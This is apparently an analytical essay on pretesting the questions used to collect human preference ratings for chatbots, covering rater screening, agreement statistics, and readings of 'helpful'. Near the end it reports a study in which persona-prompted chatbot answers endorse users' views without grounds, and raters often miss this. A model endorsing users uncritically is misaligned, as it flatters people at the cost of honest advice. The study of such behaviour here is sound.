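| Trial ratings and corrections by job applicants | PLLuM | Whether the applicant judges as the experts do |
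| "Pilot round" of 100 items with set answers | PLLuM | The same, after recruitment |
| Reports and group debriefings on the pilot round | PLLuM | Nothing directly, since the aim is to teach raters the guidelines |
| Checks for conflicting ratings of similar prompts | PLLuM | The raters and sometimes the guidelines, during collection |

Every Community Alignment rater did ten practice tasks, and 9.4 percent of the tasks were attention tests. In an attention test, only one answer relates to the prompt. If the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who reads the answers will pick the essay, whether they prefer accurate, friendly or long answers.

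Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two attention tests. They also grouped raters into queues of 500 from one country and language, and held back each queue until its members had passed at least 85 percent of their tests. The rule for individuals was weak during practice because ten tasks contain only 0.94 attention tests on average. If the tests fell at random, about 37 percent of raters saw none during practice, and only about 24 percent saw the two or more needed for removal. A queue would have had about 470 tests in all and could have moved on with 70 failures. Over the whole project, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people for failing various checks, or about one for every ten who took part.

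They also asked raters to explain their choices in writing. Auditors rated a sample of explanations from more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and 85 percent had to be medium or better before a queue could start the main collection. The auditors used the explanations to judge raters' effort, whereas survey researchers would treat them as answers to a web probe and read them to learn what raters had understood. Marta, the invented rater who liked the answer about the deposit because it taught her something, and Owen, who was thinking of the tenant, could both explain their choices well despite judging the answer on different grounds.

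In this project Marta would be the one following instructions, because Zhang and colleagues told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and not to consider what others might value. A rater like Owen, who chooses whatever would do most for the person in the prompt, is arguably answering a different question. He would still pass the attention tests, and his explanations would probably earn good marks.

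The published dataset includes explanations for 44 percent of the comparisons, or about 100,000. A researcher could still code a few hundred to see whose benefit raters had in mind, much as Lenzner and Neuert did with their web probes. The explanations are limited, however, because they are all in English so that the labelling company could audit them, although two-thirds of the comparisons were in other languages. Raters everywhere also received the task instructions in English, and the company selected raters to suit them by screening applicants for some proficiency in the language. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

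A small trial with a varied group might have found other problems. Raters over 55 had so much difficulty with the software that staff had to help them by video call, and some of their work came in late or incomplete. The instructions also warned raters that the page had two scrollbars and told them to scroll all the way down, a warning that would have been unnecessary with one scrollbar.

### Testing the answers on offer

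Zhang and colleagues did test one part of their instrument thoroughly before they collected the data. A preference question is a closed question whose options are the model's answers, so people can't choose an answer that isn't offered. To find out whether the usual options leave out what people want, the researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and selected three answers to each that reflected different values, such as a religious answer, a secular one and one in between. They added a default answer from Meta's Llama model and showed the sets to nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the five countries.

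People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. When they drew four answers from one model in the usual way, on average 15 percent of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30 percent included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they instead asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 percent. These figures are approximate because another language model judged which values each answer expressed, and its accuracy was 80 to 91 percent on answers that people had labelled.

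They used the new method to generate the answers for Community Alignment. The test that led to this change was the kind survey researchers recommend, because it found a fault in the instrument and led to a fix before the main collection. They also had evidence that the fix worked, because models learned each of the four kinds of values much better from preference data made with the new method than from data made with the old one. But a language model labeled the data in that experiment, so the experiment couldn't show whether human raters had understood the question.

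### Learning the guidelines in Poland

Seventy people applied to rate answers for PLLuM. They scored sample answers, corrected bad ones, wrote better ones and explained their judgments. The project team chose those who were consistent with the experts' evaluations, gave clear reasons and knew the subject matter. Those chosen then rated and ranked 100 items that experts had already answered. Only raters whose agreement with the experts reached a set threshold could go on, so this was a qualification test, although Kocoń and colleagues call it a pilot round. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that testing raters against designers' answers suits projects in which raters stand in for the designers.

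Even 100 items may not reveal a misreading. Suppose a rater understands "helpful" differently from the experts and so chooses differently on one item in ten, but otherwise rates perfectly. That rater would agree with the experts 90 percent of the time, which is more than careful raters usually do on such tasks. Items chosen to separate the two readings would help, but whoever chose them would first have to suspect the misreading.

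After the pilot round, raters received individual reports and met in groups to discuss their errors, align their interpretations of the guidelines and go through difficult cases. Such a meeting can also reveal a fault in the guidelines. If six raters all ranked an item "wrongly" and give the same reason, the guidelines are the most likely cause. But this requires someone to treat the mistakes as evidence about the guidelines, and Kocoń and colleagues describe the meetings as training.

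The guidelines had a problem that testing could have found, because they defined helpfulness differently in the two tasks. In the ranking task, raters judged how far an answer responded to the prompt "fully and usefully from a user perspective". In the rating task, they judged whether an answer fulfilled the request and followed instructions. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence definition of inflation, and one model writes a sentence while the other writes a clear, informative page. The page may be fuller and more useful, but only the sentence does what the user asked. A rater who followed the guidelines could therefore prefer the page in the ranking task and the sentence in the rating task. The project merged the two kinds of data, but the effect was probably small, because only 2,307 of the 57,374 pairs came from the rating task, where helpfulness was also just one of seven scores that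 the project averaged.

During collection, senior raters looked for conflicting ratings of similar prompts, checked for misunderstandings and noted gaps in the guidelines. In the raters' work on either project, only this step explicitly allows for faults in the instructions, and it relies on disagreement to reveal them. The project also monitored how often raters discarded items, but when the rate was too high, it re-examined the prompts or the raters' readiness.

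### Choosing a design by agreement

Some teams compare two versions of a rating task before they choose one, though usually by how much the raters agree. Stureborg and colleagues, at Duke University, studied whether language models could answer a worry about vaccines by appealing to something the reader already believes. For example, an answer about side effects might refer to the reader's strong support for the military. The researchers first tried scoring answers among themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, and found it hard to tell "well tailored" from "very well tailored".

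They then ran a split-ballot experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some raters scored single answers, and others compared two answers and could call them equal. Raters who compared answers agreed 57.3 percent of the time, against 44.2 percent for those who scored them. Scoring also produced more ties (19.5 against 8.5 percent), so it discarded more information about small differences.

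Part of that gap comes from the ties. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, people choosing at random with these shares of ties would agree 42.6 percent of the time when comparing and 36.2 percent when scoring. The raters beat chance by about 15 points when they compared answers and by 8 when they scored them. Comparing still looks better, but neither group agreed very much. The question itself could be the cause of the low agreement, because it set five criteria for a well-tailored answer. The answer had to address the worry, use the reader's opinion, accept that opinion as true, connect it to the answer and be stronger for having done so. Two careful raters can disagree because they weigh these criteria differently, and an interviewer could find this out by asking which criterion decided the choice.

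To address the low agreement, the researchers invited back only the 8 percent of raters who had scored best on the tutorial examples. Agreement rose to 73.2 percent, a larger improvement than changing the format had produced. The researchers also raised the pay from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, offered $100 bonuses and sent raters feedback, so nobody can say how much the selection contributed. The tutorial scores don't show whether the other 92 percent were careless or weighed the criteria differently from the researchers.

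Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, ran two pilots before they labelled a large collection of acted speech. Raters listened to short clips in Thai and chose the emotion they heard: angry, happy, sad, frustrated, neutral or something else. Applicants had to pass what the researchers call a pretest, although in survey terms it was a qualification test. They had to watch a tutorial, label at least five of ten clips correctly, and name an animal whose sound the researchers had inserted in the tutorial to check that they were paying attention.

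| | First pilot (350 clips) | Second pilot (350 clips) | Full collection (27,854 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who passed the test | 40.1% | 23.5% | 55.9% |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.379 | 0.397 | 0.413 |
| Majority chose the emotion the actor was playing | 54.9% | 60.0% | 59.2% |

For the second pilot, the researchers added sound examples to the tutorial, replaced the test clips with more obvious ones and added three questions that asked which of two clips better expressed an emotion. The pass rate nearly halved. They suspected that the comparisons were too subjective and dropped them for the full collection. The decision looks right, because the pass rate more than doubled and the labels were about as good. The result also shows that a harder test can turn away people who would have done the work well, and a team that ran only the harder version would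 not see how well those people work.

The study in the last row of the table is unusual because it checked the labels against something other than the raters' judgments. The researchers knew which emotion each actor was playing, so they could see whether a change to the procedure made raters more accurate or only made them agree more.

The full collection also exposed a problem that the pilots hadn't fixed. Raters often confused "frustrated" with "angry", "sad" or "neutral", and Wongpithayadisai and colleagues recommend clearer definitions for such categories. Interviewing raters about how they told frustration from anger could have revealed the confusion before 984 people started labelling. The researchers advise users to drop every clip whose agreement score is below 0.71. This raises alpha from 0.413 to 0.692, above the commonly recommended minimum of 0.667, but leaves only 14,182 of the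 27,854 clips. The remaining labels match the actors' emotions more often (77.2 percent), so the filter removes errors, but it probably also removes a lot of quiet or ambiguous speech, which is common outside a studio.

A team can reduce validity in less obvious ways by trying to increase agreement. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team chose to label longer exchanges rather than single sentences because this would increase agreement. As a result, a sexual remark that a lawyer repeated several times in one exchange counted only once. The researcher pointed out that repetition has its own effect on listeners.

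### What agreement can't distinguish

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams, nine of whom had also managed one. They identified five sources of problems. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Source | Definition | On a rating screen |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater doesn't follow the instructions | Someone judges two answers by their opening lines |
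| Ambiguity | The instructions don't contain enough information | Nobody has said whether a kind but inaccurate answer can be "more helpful" |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | The prompt is "Should I take it?", with nothing before it |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the rater's own values or beliefs | One rater likes blunt advice and another finds it rude |
| Identity | The label comes from the wrong kind of rater | Someone asks a chatbot to choose |

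Any of these can look like disagreement, but they need different remedies. Retraining raters may correct errors, but it doesn't add context missing from a prompt, and rejecting their work doesn't clarify ambiguous instructions. According to Harvey and colleagues, an earlier study found that some managers treated every case of low agreement as error, rejected the work of many raters and refused to pay them.

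Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions whether disagreement comes from subjectivity or ambiguity. This fits a task such as labelling legal documents, where a team wants everybody to apply one standard. It fits preference data less well, since designers often want to record personal taste, and Harvey and colleagues note that agreement may not be meaningful for such tasks.

Of the ten people they interviewed, eight looked over a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, seven calculated agreement, and four compared labels with set answers. All three checks happen after people have started labelling. The authors also list the decisions that affect quality at every stage of a project, from choosing the data to merging the labels. The list includes whether to test the raters, how to train them and how long the guidelines should be. It doesn't include whether to try out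 the question on a few people first. The closest item is whether to ask raters for feedback.

Only two of the ten saw particular value in having the same rater label an item twice to check test-retest reliability. Another asked, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Harvey and colleagues cite other researchers who found only 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. The share among relevant papers must be higher, since many of the 80,000 involved no labelling, but the practice is clearly rare. Repeating items would help to distinguish careless raters, who change their answers, from raters with a settled view, whether or not that view is right.

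One interviewee's team tested its draft categories by asking raters who knew the relevant theories to score each one for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory. This tests the instrument itself and takes little effort. As in the *ReAct* trial, though, people judged how clear the wording was without having to say what it meant to them. The team would have learned more by asking each person to explain a category in their own words and then comparing the explanations.

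### Why the question goes untested

Reviewers' expectations are probably part of the reason. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, though several said it doesn't guarantee correct labels. They thought others would not accept their data without it. One described a gap between what reviewers consider good enough and what researchers should be doing. Readers can compare an agreement score in a table with the score from the last project, whereas an interview produces a few pages about what people thought a word meant. Omissions are also easy to miss in published accounts because, as Coyne notes, technical reports often justify such design choices only partly or not at all.

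Cost seems a weaker reason. At Community Alignment's hourly rates of $28 to $90, ten one-hour interviews would cost $280 to $900 in raters' pay. If each of its 233,319 comparisons took only a minute, raters' pay for the main collection would be at least $109,000. Interviewers and analysts cost more than raters, but a team with that budget could probably afford them. Smaller teams have less choice, and seven of the ten people in the interviews said that money or time kept them from regularly using expert raters.

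Time matters more. Zhang and colleagues collected their data in two waves, of 25 and 18 days. Two rounds of interviews, with time between them to analyse transcripts and rewrite a question, could easily take as long as either wave. A team might also have to postpone training a model, and the people waiting for it would notice the delay long before they noticed a misread question.

When a labelling company recruits, screens and audits the raters, researchers may have little direct contact with them. Confused raters then have to go to a manager, who can answer their questions without telling the researchers. For example, the Community Alignment raters could ask questions during the practice phase, and tallying those questions would have been an easy way to start a pretest. Whether researchers receive such a tally depends on their arrangement with the company, which may not volunteer one because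 its client is paying for labels.

Researchers who label data may also not know the survey methods. One machine learning interviewee said their team was learning "best practices that already exist", mostly from qualitative researchers. Another joked that political scientists had been using pairwise comparisons for a long time "and hiding it from everybody else". These interviews are better evidence about universities than about companies that build chatbots, because all ten interviewees held research jobs in North America and half had worked on legal material.

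Some companies may well test their questions and publish nothing about it. The eight people who looked over samples of labels did so informally and neither documented nor published the results. Conversations with raters would be even easier to leave out of a paper, and a company might regard carefully tested rating instructions as a trade secret. OpenAI's revisions to the InstructGPT instructions could have come partly from such conversations. But unpublished tests can't help other teams, who have to discover for themselves that raters disagree about what a word like "helpful" means.

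## What do raters take "helpful" to mean, and which misreadings would a pretest catch?

Raters can pass attention tests, match the experts' answers and explain their choices well while having different ideas of what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues imagined three such raters, one who takes it to mean informative, one emotionally supportive and one actionable. Suppose a user writes that the hospital has postponed his mother's operation for the second time. An informative answer explains why hospitals postpone operations, a supportive one recognises how worrying the wait must be, and an actionable one lists what to ask when he rings the hospital. Each rater would pick a different answer, even though all three did the task carefully.

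This is an argument rather than a measurement, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not ask raters what they meant by "helpful" and so can't say how many hold each reading. Most raters may have all three in mind and weigh them differently from one pair to the next. The study analysed scores for how much people liked chatbot answers and how harmful they found certain prompts, to test whether people score the same thing the same way twice.

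### Measurement invariance

What fails in the hospital example is measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same construct in every group of people who answer it. Statisticians usually express it with an equation. If people score answers on a scale, each score is

score = a + b × quality + error.

Here a is where a person's scores start, so a generous person has a higher a. The slope, b, is how much the score rises as quality increases. Strict invariance requires a, b and the spread of the errors to be the same in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a paper on giving personality tests to language models, also describes metric invariance, a weaker form that requires only b to be the same.

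Suppose French raters score every answer half a point higher than American raters but otherwise respond to the same things. Metric invariance holds, because only the intercept a differs. The two countries' average scores wouldn't be comparable, but preference data would be unaffected, because the extra half point applies to both answers in a pair and cancels out when a rater chooses between them.

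Different readings of "helpful" do more damage because they change b. A rater who reads the word as "informative" gives higher scores to answers with more information and ignores warmth, while one who reads it as "supportive" does the reverse. Having raters choose between two answers doesn't cancel out this difference.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, testing for invariance requires information about the raters and several questions about the same construct, but most rating screens ask only one question. The tests also compare groups defined beforehand, such as countries or age groups. They could therefore miss the difference between Marta and Owen, the invented raters who judged the deposit answers on different grounds, if the two belong to the same groups.

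### How two readings pass the usual checks

Suppose half the raters read "helpful" as informative and half as supportive, and everybody applies their own reading perfectly. The two readings lead to different choices on 40 percent of pairs. Two raters picked at random share a reading half the time, and then they agree on every pair. The other half of the time, they agree only on the 60 percent of pairs where the readings coincide. Overall, they agree on

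0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

of pairs. In general, if a share s of raters hold one reading, the rest hold the other, and the readings conflict on a share c of pairs, two raters agree on 1 − 2s(1 − s)c of pairs.

Agreement of 80 percent is higher than the 63 to 77 percent in the three early projects described in the last section. If the team also showed raters some pairs twice, it would find every rater perfectly consistent. It would probably conclude that the question was clear, even though the winner in two pairs out of five would depend on which rater saw the pair.

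| How raters read the question | Two raters agree | One rater repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half informative, half supportive | 80% | 100% |
| Nine in ten informative, one in ten supportive | 93% | 100% |
| Everyone supportive | 100% | 100% |
| Half and half, and each rater slips on one choice in ten | 69% | 82% |
| Everyone supportive, with the same slips | 82% | 82% |

If the designers meant "informative", a team in which half the raters read "helpful" that way and half read it as "supportive" gets 20 percent of its judgments wrong. When every rater reads it as "supportive", 40 percent are wrong, yet agreement rises to 100 percent. Anyone who chose between the two datasets by agreement would pick the worse one.

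Using a language model as the rater doesn't solve this problem. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), researchers had a language model score the same material five times. The scores matched almost perfectly across runs (an intraclass correlation of at least 0.994 out of 1), but the researchers still warned that "consistency is not validity". A model that misreads an instruction is likely to misread it the same way in every run.

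When there are two camps, the choices do contain traces of them. With the slips in the table, two raters with the same reading agree on 82 percent of pairs and two with different readings on 56 percent. On ten shared pairs, that is about eight agreements against about six, a gap that chance can easily hide or create. Most projects have only a few people judge each pair, so two raters seldom share even ten. A team could give everyone the same fifty pairs and look for camps, but people who simply prefer warmer answers would leave the same pattern as people who misread the question. (Whether either is an error is a separate matter.)

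Discarding disputed pairs makes the traces harder to find. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with over 6,400 raters, dropped items on which raters differed widely, on the grounds that the items were too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This may well have removed careless work. But in the invented half-and-half example without slips, keeping only the pairs on which three raters are unanimous would leave 70 percent of the pairs and cut the share on which the two readings conflict from 40 to 14 percent. Most of the pairs that could have exposed the problem would be gone, and the remaining ones would show no disagreement.

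The *HelpSteer3-Preference* instructions also varied by task. Raters of code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and raters of answers in other languages had to penalise replies in the wrong language. These changes were sensible, but they meant that "better" had different meanings in different parts of the dataset, so interviewing raters about one part would reveal little about the others.

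### What PRISM and PluriHarms show

Ghafouri and colleagues offer data on a different failure, in which people answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers and seemed to have no view.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

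These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32 percent of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however consistent the raters are. The PluriHarms figure is close to what the threshold alone would produce.

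Another problem with the PRISM figure is that, although the two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the chatbot's answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 71 pairs the answers differed, and a careful rater should often give different answers different scores.

An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9 percent) inconsistent at the same similarity cut-off. The paper doesn't explain why the main analysis used only 683. The rate stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If raters were reacting to changes in the prompt, it should fall as the prompts become more alike. This suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from something else, probably differences between the answers.

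PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the analysis relies on seven pairs of similar ones. The researchers coded the two prompts in four of these pairs as differing in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner asks for days of systematic abuse, with injuries. On these four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. The researchers count these cases as consistent in a later analysis, but the headline figure includes them among its 240 inconsistent pairs. About 44 percent of that total is therefore people answering as expected.

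The other three pairs are a fairer test because, according to the researchers, each makes the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of scores, 82 (29 percent) differed by more than 15 points and 47 (17 percent) by more than 30. One person scored a request to override a reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so one version sounded more harmful to people in general, but this wording effect explains only part of the differences. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22 percent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. A split-ballot experiment would have detected the difference between the reactor prompts but found none between the app prompts, because individual raters' scores moved in opposite directions and the changes cancelled out in the averages.

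The app prompts may also not be equivalent. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "the detailed steps". Elsewhere in the analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated intention to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score. One researcher coded all seven pairs, and they acknowledge that someone else should check the coding.

They also surveyed 15 people using a few reworded items. One changed "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?" This is the closest the paper comes to testing the wording of a rating question, but they don't report a separate result for it. About 13 percent of participants (two people) shifted by 15 points or more on prompts with equivalent meanings. Yet the average scores for the two versions differed by nearly 18 points, which is hard to reconcile with only two people moving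 that far.

### Sorting 44 repeated items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues returned to PRISM and kept only the cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion (non-attitude) | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
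| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | Advice on a cookbook, when the user had asked for a story | 100, 50 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | The chatbot repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | The chatbot agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

These cases show that some people score identical answers very differently. They don't show how often, because the 44 include no one who gave the same score again, and the paper doesn't give the number of exact repeats in the dataset. The cases also aren't independent, since the three scores for "Hello" make up three pairs.

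Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores, so the sorting depends on what they could imagine. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into that category, and they take the link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they had used the kind of content to decide the category, so the link is partly a result of how they sorted the cases.

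The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no opinion, but they may also have been scoring the whole conversation, grown tired of stock phrases, or misunderstood the slider. An interviewer could have asked them why their scores differed. The cookbook case is the most relevant to "helpful", because a rater could justify 100 if the word means that the answer has some useful ideas, but only 50 or less if it means that the answer is what the user asked for. The same person may have used both readings on different occasions. Repeating items would reveal the change in scores but not the reason for it.

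### Filtering out the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that rater inconsistency affects the final labels. They report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters shifts average scores by 13.2 points and reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Both numbers are weaker than they look. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, an appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters, in which 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the consistent half and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The appendix doesn't give the number of prompts, but 17 is 18.6 percent of about 91, while the two counts together, 28, are 18.6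 percent of about 150. If the total is 150, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11 percent of verdicts. The appendix also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if a random half of the raters were removed, so neither percentage has a baseline.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. The researchers sorted prompts into harm themes and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They did not repeat any prompts. By this measure, someone who gave every prompt about cruelty to animals a 90 would look more consistent than someone who carefully distinguished mild cases from severe ones. People who react strongly to a theme as a whole may also give higher scores, which could partly explain why consistent raters judged prompts as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering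 by this measure would improve a reward model. Filtering could make the model worse if it removes the people who make the finest distinctions.

### What a helpfulness score leaves out

Raters can also agree on what "helpful" means and still give scores that leave out something the designers care about. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema et al., 2024) studied answers for voice assistants. GPT-4 answered 80 everyday prompts, and three people rated each answer as text and as audio, scoring several criteria from 0 to 2.

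| Criterion | Text | Audio | Agreement between raters (text, audio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.96, 0.91 |
| Right amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 | 0.73, 0.79 |
| Right length | 1.70 | 1.44 | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Easy to understand | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.73, 0.77 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha.) People found the answers too long when they heard them, but just as helpful. Researchers who asked only about helpfulness would have concluded that answers written for the screen work equally well aloud. Helpfulness was also the criterion in this table on which raters agreed most, so researchers who chose a question by agreement would have picked the one that didn't show the difference.

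One explanation is that raters took "helpful" to be about content and could record complaints about length elsewhere. Another is that nearly every answer already had the top score, so the scale had no room to show a difference. If helpfulness had been the only question, length might have lowered the score, because raters would have had nowhere else to object to it. The experiment can't test this because everyone saw the full list of criteria.

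Cho and colleagues then collected about 20,000 comparisons in which people listened to two answers and chose the one that suited a voice assistant better. They deliberately left the choice open, but some raters complained that the task was too open-ended, so the researchers added a list of criteria that raters could consult. The complaints were in effect a small, accidental pretest, though only raters who felt unsure had a reason to complain.

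The added criteria may also have influenced what raters noticed, as the examples did in the experiment on financial knowledge. Before the main work, raters had to match the researchers' choices on ten trial items and received feedback until they did. The data therefore mix raters' preferences with what the researchers taught them.

These raters sometimes preferred shorter answers and sometimes longer ones. In later comparisons between models, they often preferred the more succinct answer. But when a user asked which nation had colonized Goa, they preferred a longer answer with some related facts to the single word "Portugal". A pretest with only one of these cases would have suggested the wrong rule about length.

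### When agreeing with the user sounds helpful

Agreeableness is harder to deal with because raters may not notice it. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no particular role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the answers for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the user, offering another view of the situation, and endorsing the user's own view. "They clearly don't respect you" counts as an endorsement because the writer can't know it, while "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" does not.

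Both roles made the answers more soothing. The friend endorsed the user's view more often, while the therapist endorsed it less often and offered more alternatives. The friend's answers stated other people's motives or the likely outcome as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's.

The researchers then showed 94 adults in the United States one post each, from a set of 30, along with all three answers to it. Participants looked for the nine behaviours and rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The average rating was 2.73 with no role, 2.87 with the friend role and 2.78 with the therapist role. By majority vote, participants noticed only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, even though the questionnaire asked about them directly.

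Raters may have noticed endorsement even though the helpfulness scores were nearly equal. If every rater had taken a full point off each answer that presented someone's motives as fact, the 13-percentage-point difference in how often that happened would have lowered the friend's average by only about 0.13, which is less than the study's uncertainty. Comparing the helpfulness scores of answers with and without endorsement would have been more informative.

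The 18 out of 30 is more direct evidence, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The two experts also agreed only weakly about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, against 0.80 for soothing), so the concept may not be clear enough for anyone to apply reliably, although the 30 are the cases on which they agreed.

A rater who gives a high score to an answer that endorses the user's view may have noticed the endorsement and considered it helpful, because friends are supposed to take your side, or may not have noticed it. Chi and colleagues did not ask participants what they had meant by "helpful", so their results can't separate the two explanations. Interviews could, at least in part. If a rater says "it's on her side, that's what she needs", the designers might want to discuss that view in the instructions. If a rater never mentions the endorsement,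 even when asked what the answer claims about the other person, the rater needs training or the designers need a different rater. A clearer definition of "helpful" would do little for someone who can't see the behaviour it excludes.

### Which methods catch which failures

When most raters are indifferent between two answers, the team learns that the question doesn't work for that pair. But human preference datasets rarely let raters express indifference because it seems to add no information about the two answers, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains.

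*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more cautious design. It offered five options, including "about the same", and ten people repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a small group, but repeating the judgments takes little work and would suit a pilot. The drawback of keeping only the "much better" pairs is that they are the easy ones, on which different readings of the question are less likely to matter.

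Fatigue has had less attention. The hate-speech experiments didn't test for it, so its entry in the table is a suggestion about what would work.

| Failure | What happens on a rating screen | What detects it | What tends to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear term | Raters settle on different readings of "helpful" | Interviews or written probes, with pairs on which the readings conflict | Repeated pairs; qualification tests |
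| Shifted meaning | A rater means "informative" for recipes and "supportive" for grief, or changes reading during the work | Interviews that cover several kinds of prompt, some of them held after many comparisons | One short interview; agreement between raters |
| No opinion | The rater has to choose and picks an answer anyway | Repeated pairs; an "about the same" option | Agreement between raters, which is also low for hard pairs; interviews, if people make up a reason |
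| Fatigue | Later judgments are hastier | Pairs in random order, with early and late judgments compared; early pairs repeated at the end | Interviews about a handful of pairs |
| Layout effect | A different screen produces different choices | A split-ballot experiment | Repeated pairs on the same screen; interviews, since people rarely know that the layout influenced them |
| Shared misreading | Everyone judges by their own taste, when the designers meant the user's needs | Interviews, if the designers have written down what they mean; choices by the people who wrote the prompts | Repeated pairs; agreement between raters; a split-ballot experiment, unless the new wording changes the reading |

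Interviews and statistics complement each other more than the table suggests. A misreading that every rater shares doesn't show up in their choices, but it is the easiest kind for an interviewer to find. If each interview has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, five interviews have a 97 percent chance of exposing it, compared with the 23 percent calculated earlier for a misreading that one in ten raters holds.

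Of the methods in the table, only a check against someone outside the project can catch a misreading that raters and designers share. If the designers also believe that taking the user's side is always helpful, an interviewer who hears a rater say so will record no problem. The interviewer will also miss anything that neither raters nor designers notice. The study of emotional support found the missed endorsements only because the researchers had already defined endorsement and asked clinically trained people to look for it.

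## When raters read a question differently, is the question at fault?

The advice to write down what a question means before testing it assumes that the designers' meaning is the one that counts. That assumption is reasonable for a government survey that defines what a bedroom is, but less clearly so for a question about what helps people.

In this invented case, a man tells a chatbot that his dog has died after eating grapes and that he waited until morning to call a vet. He asks whether the dog would have lived if he had gone that night. One answer reads, "Probably, yes. Most dogs recover if a vet treats them within a few hours." The other offers condolences and mentions that many owners don't know grapes are dangerous, but it never answers the question. In a cognitive interview, Ruth picks the blunt answer:

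> "He asked a straight question and that's the answer. The other one dodges it."

Karim picks the gentle one:

> "It's true, but what's he going to do with it? The dog's dead. The second one might actually get him through the night."

Both raters read everything, and both were thinking of the man rather than themselves. The interviewer has found that they interpreted "helpful" differently and has to decide whether to report a fault in the question.

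### What the raters are for

That decision depends on why the company is asking raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles they might have. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so they should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. In the second, raters provide evidence about a fact or about what some community believes or prefers. In the third, raters have authority, so their choices give the company a reason to act because of who they are, even if the company disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, which would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company would probably have to agree to be bound by it.

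The example questions in the table are Coyne's. He does not discuss pretests, so the last two columns apply his roles to the case of the dog.

| Raters' role | A question that fits it | Ruth and Karim's difference | What a pretest should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | "Which best fits company policy?" | An error by at least one of them, if the company has a view | Compare raters' readings with the designers' and reword until they match |
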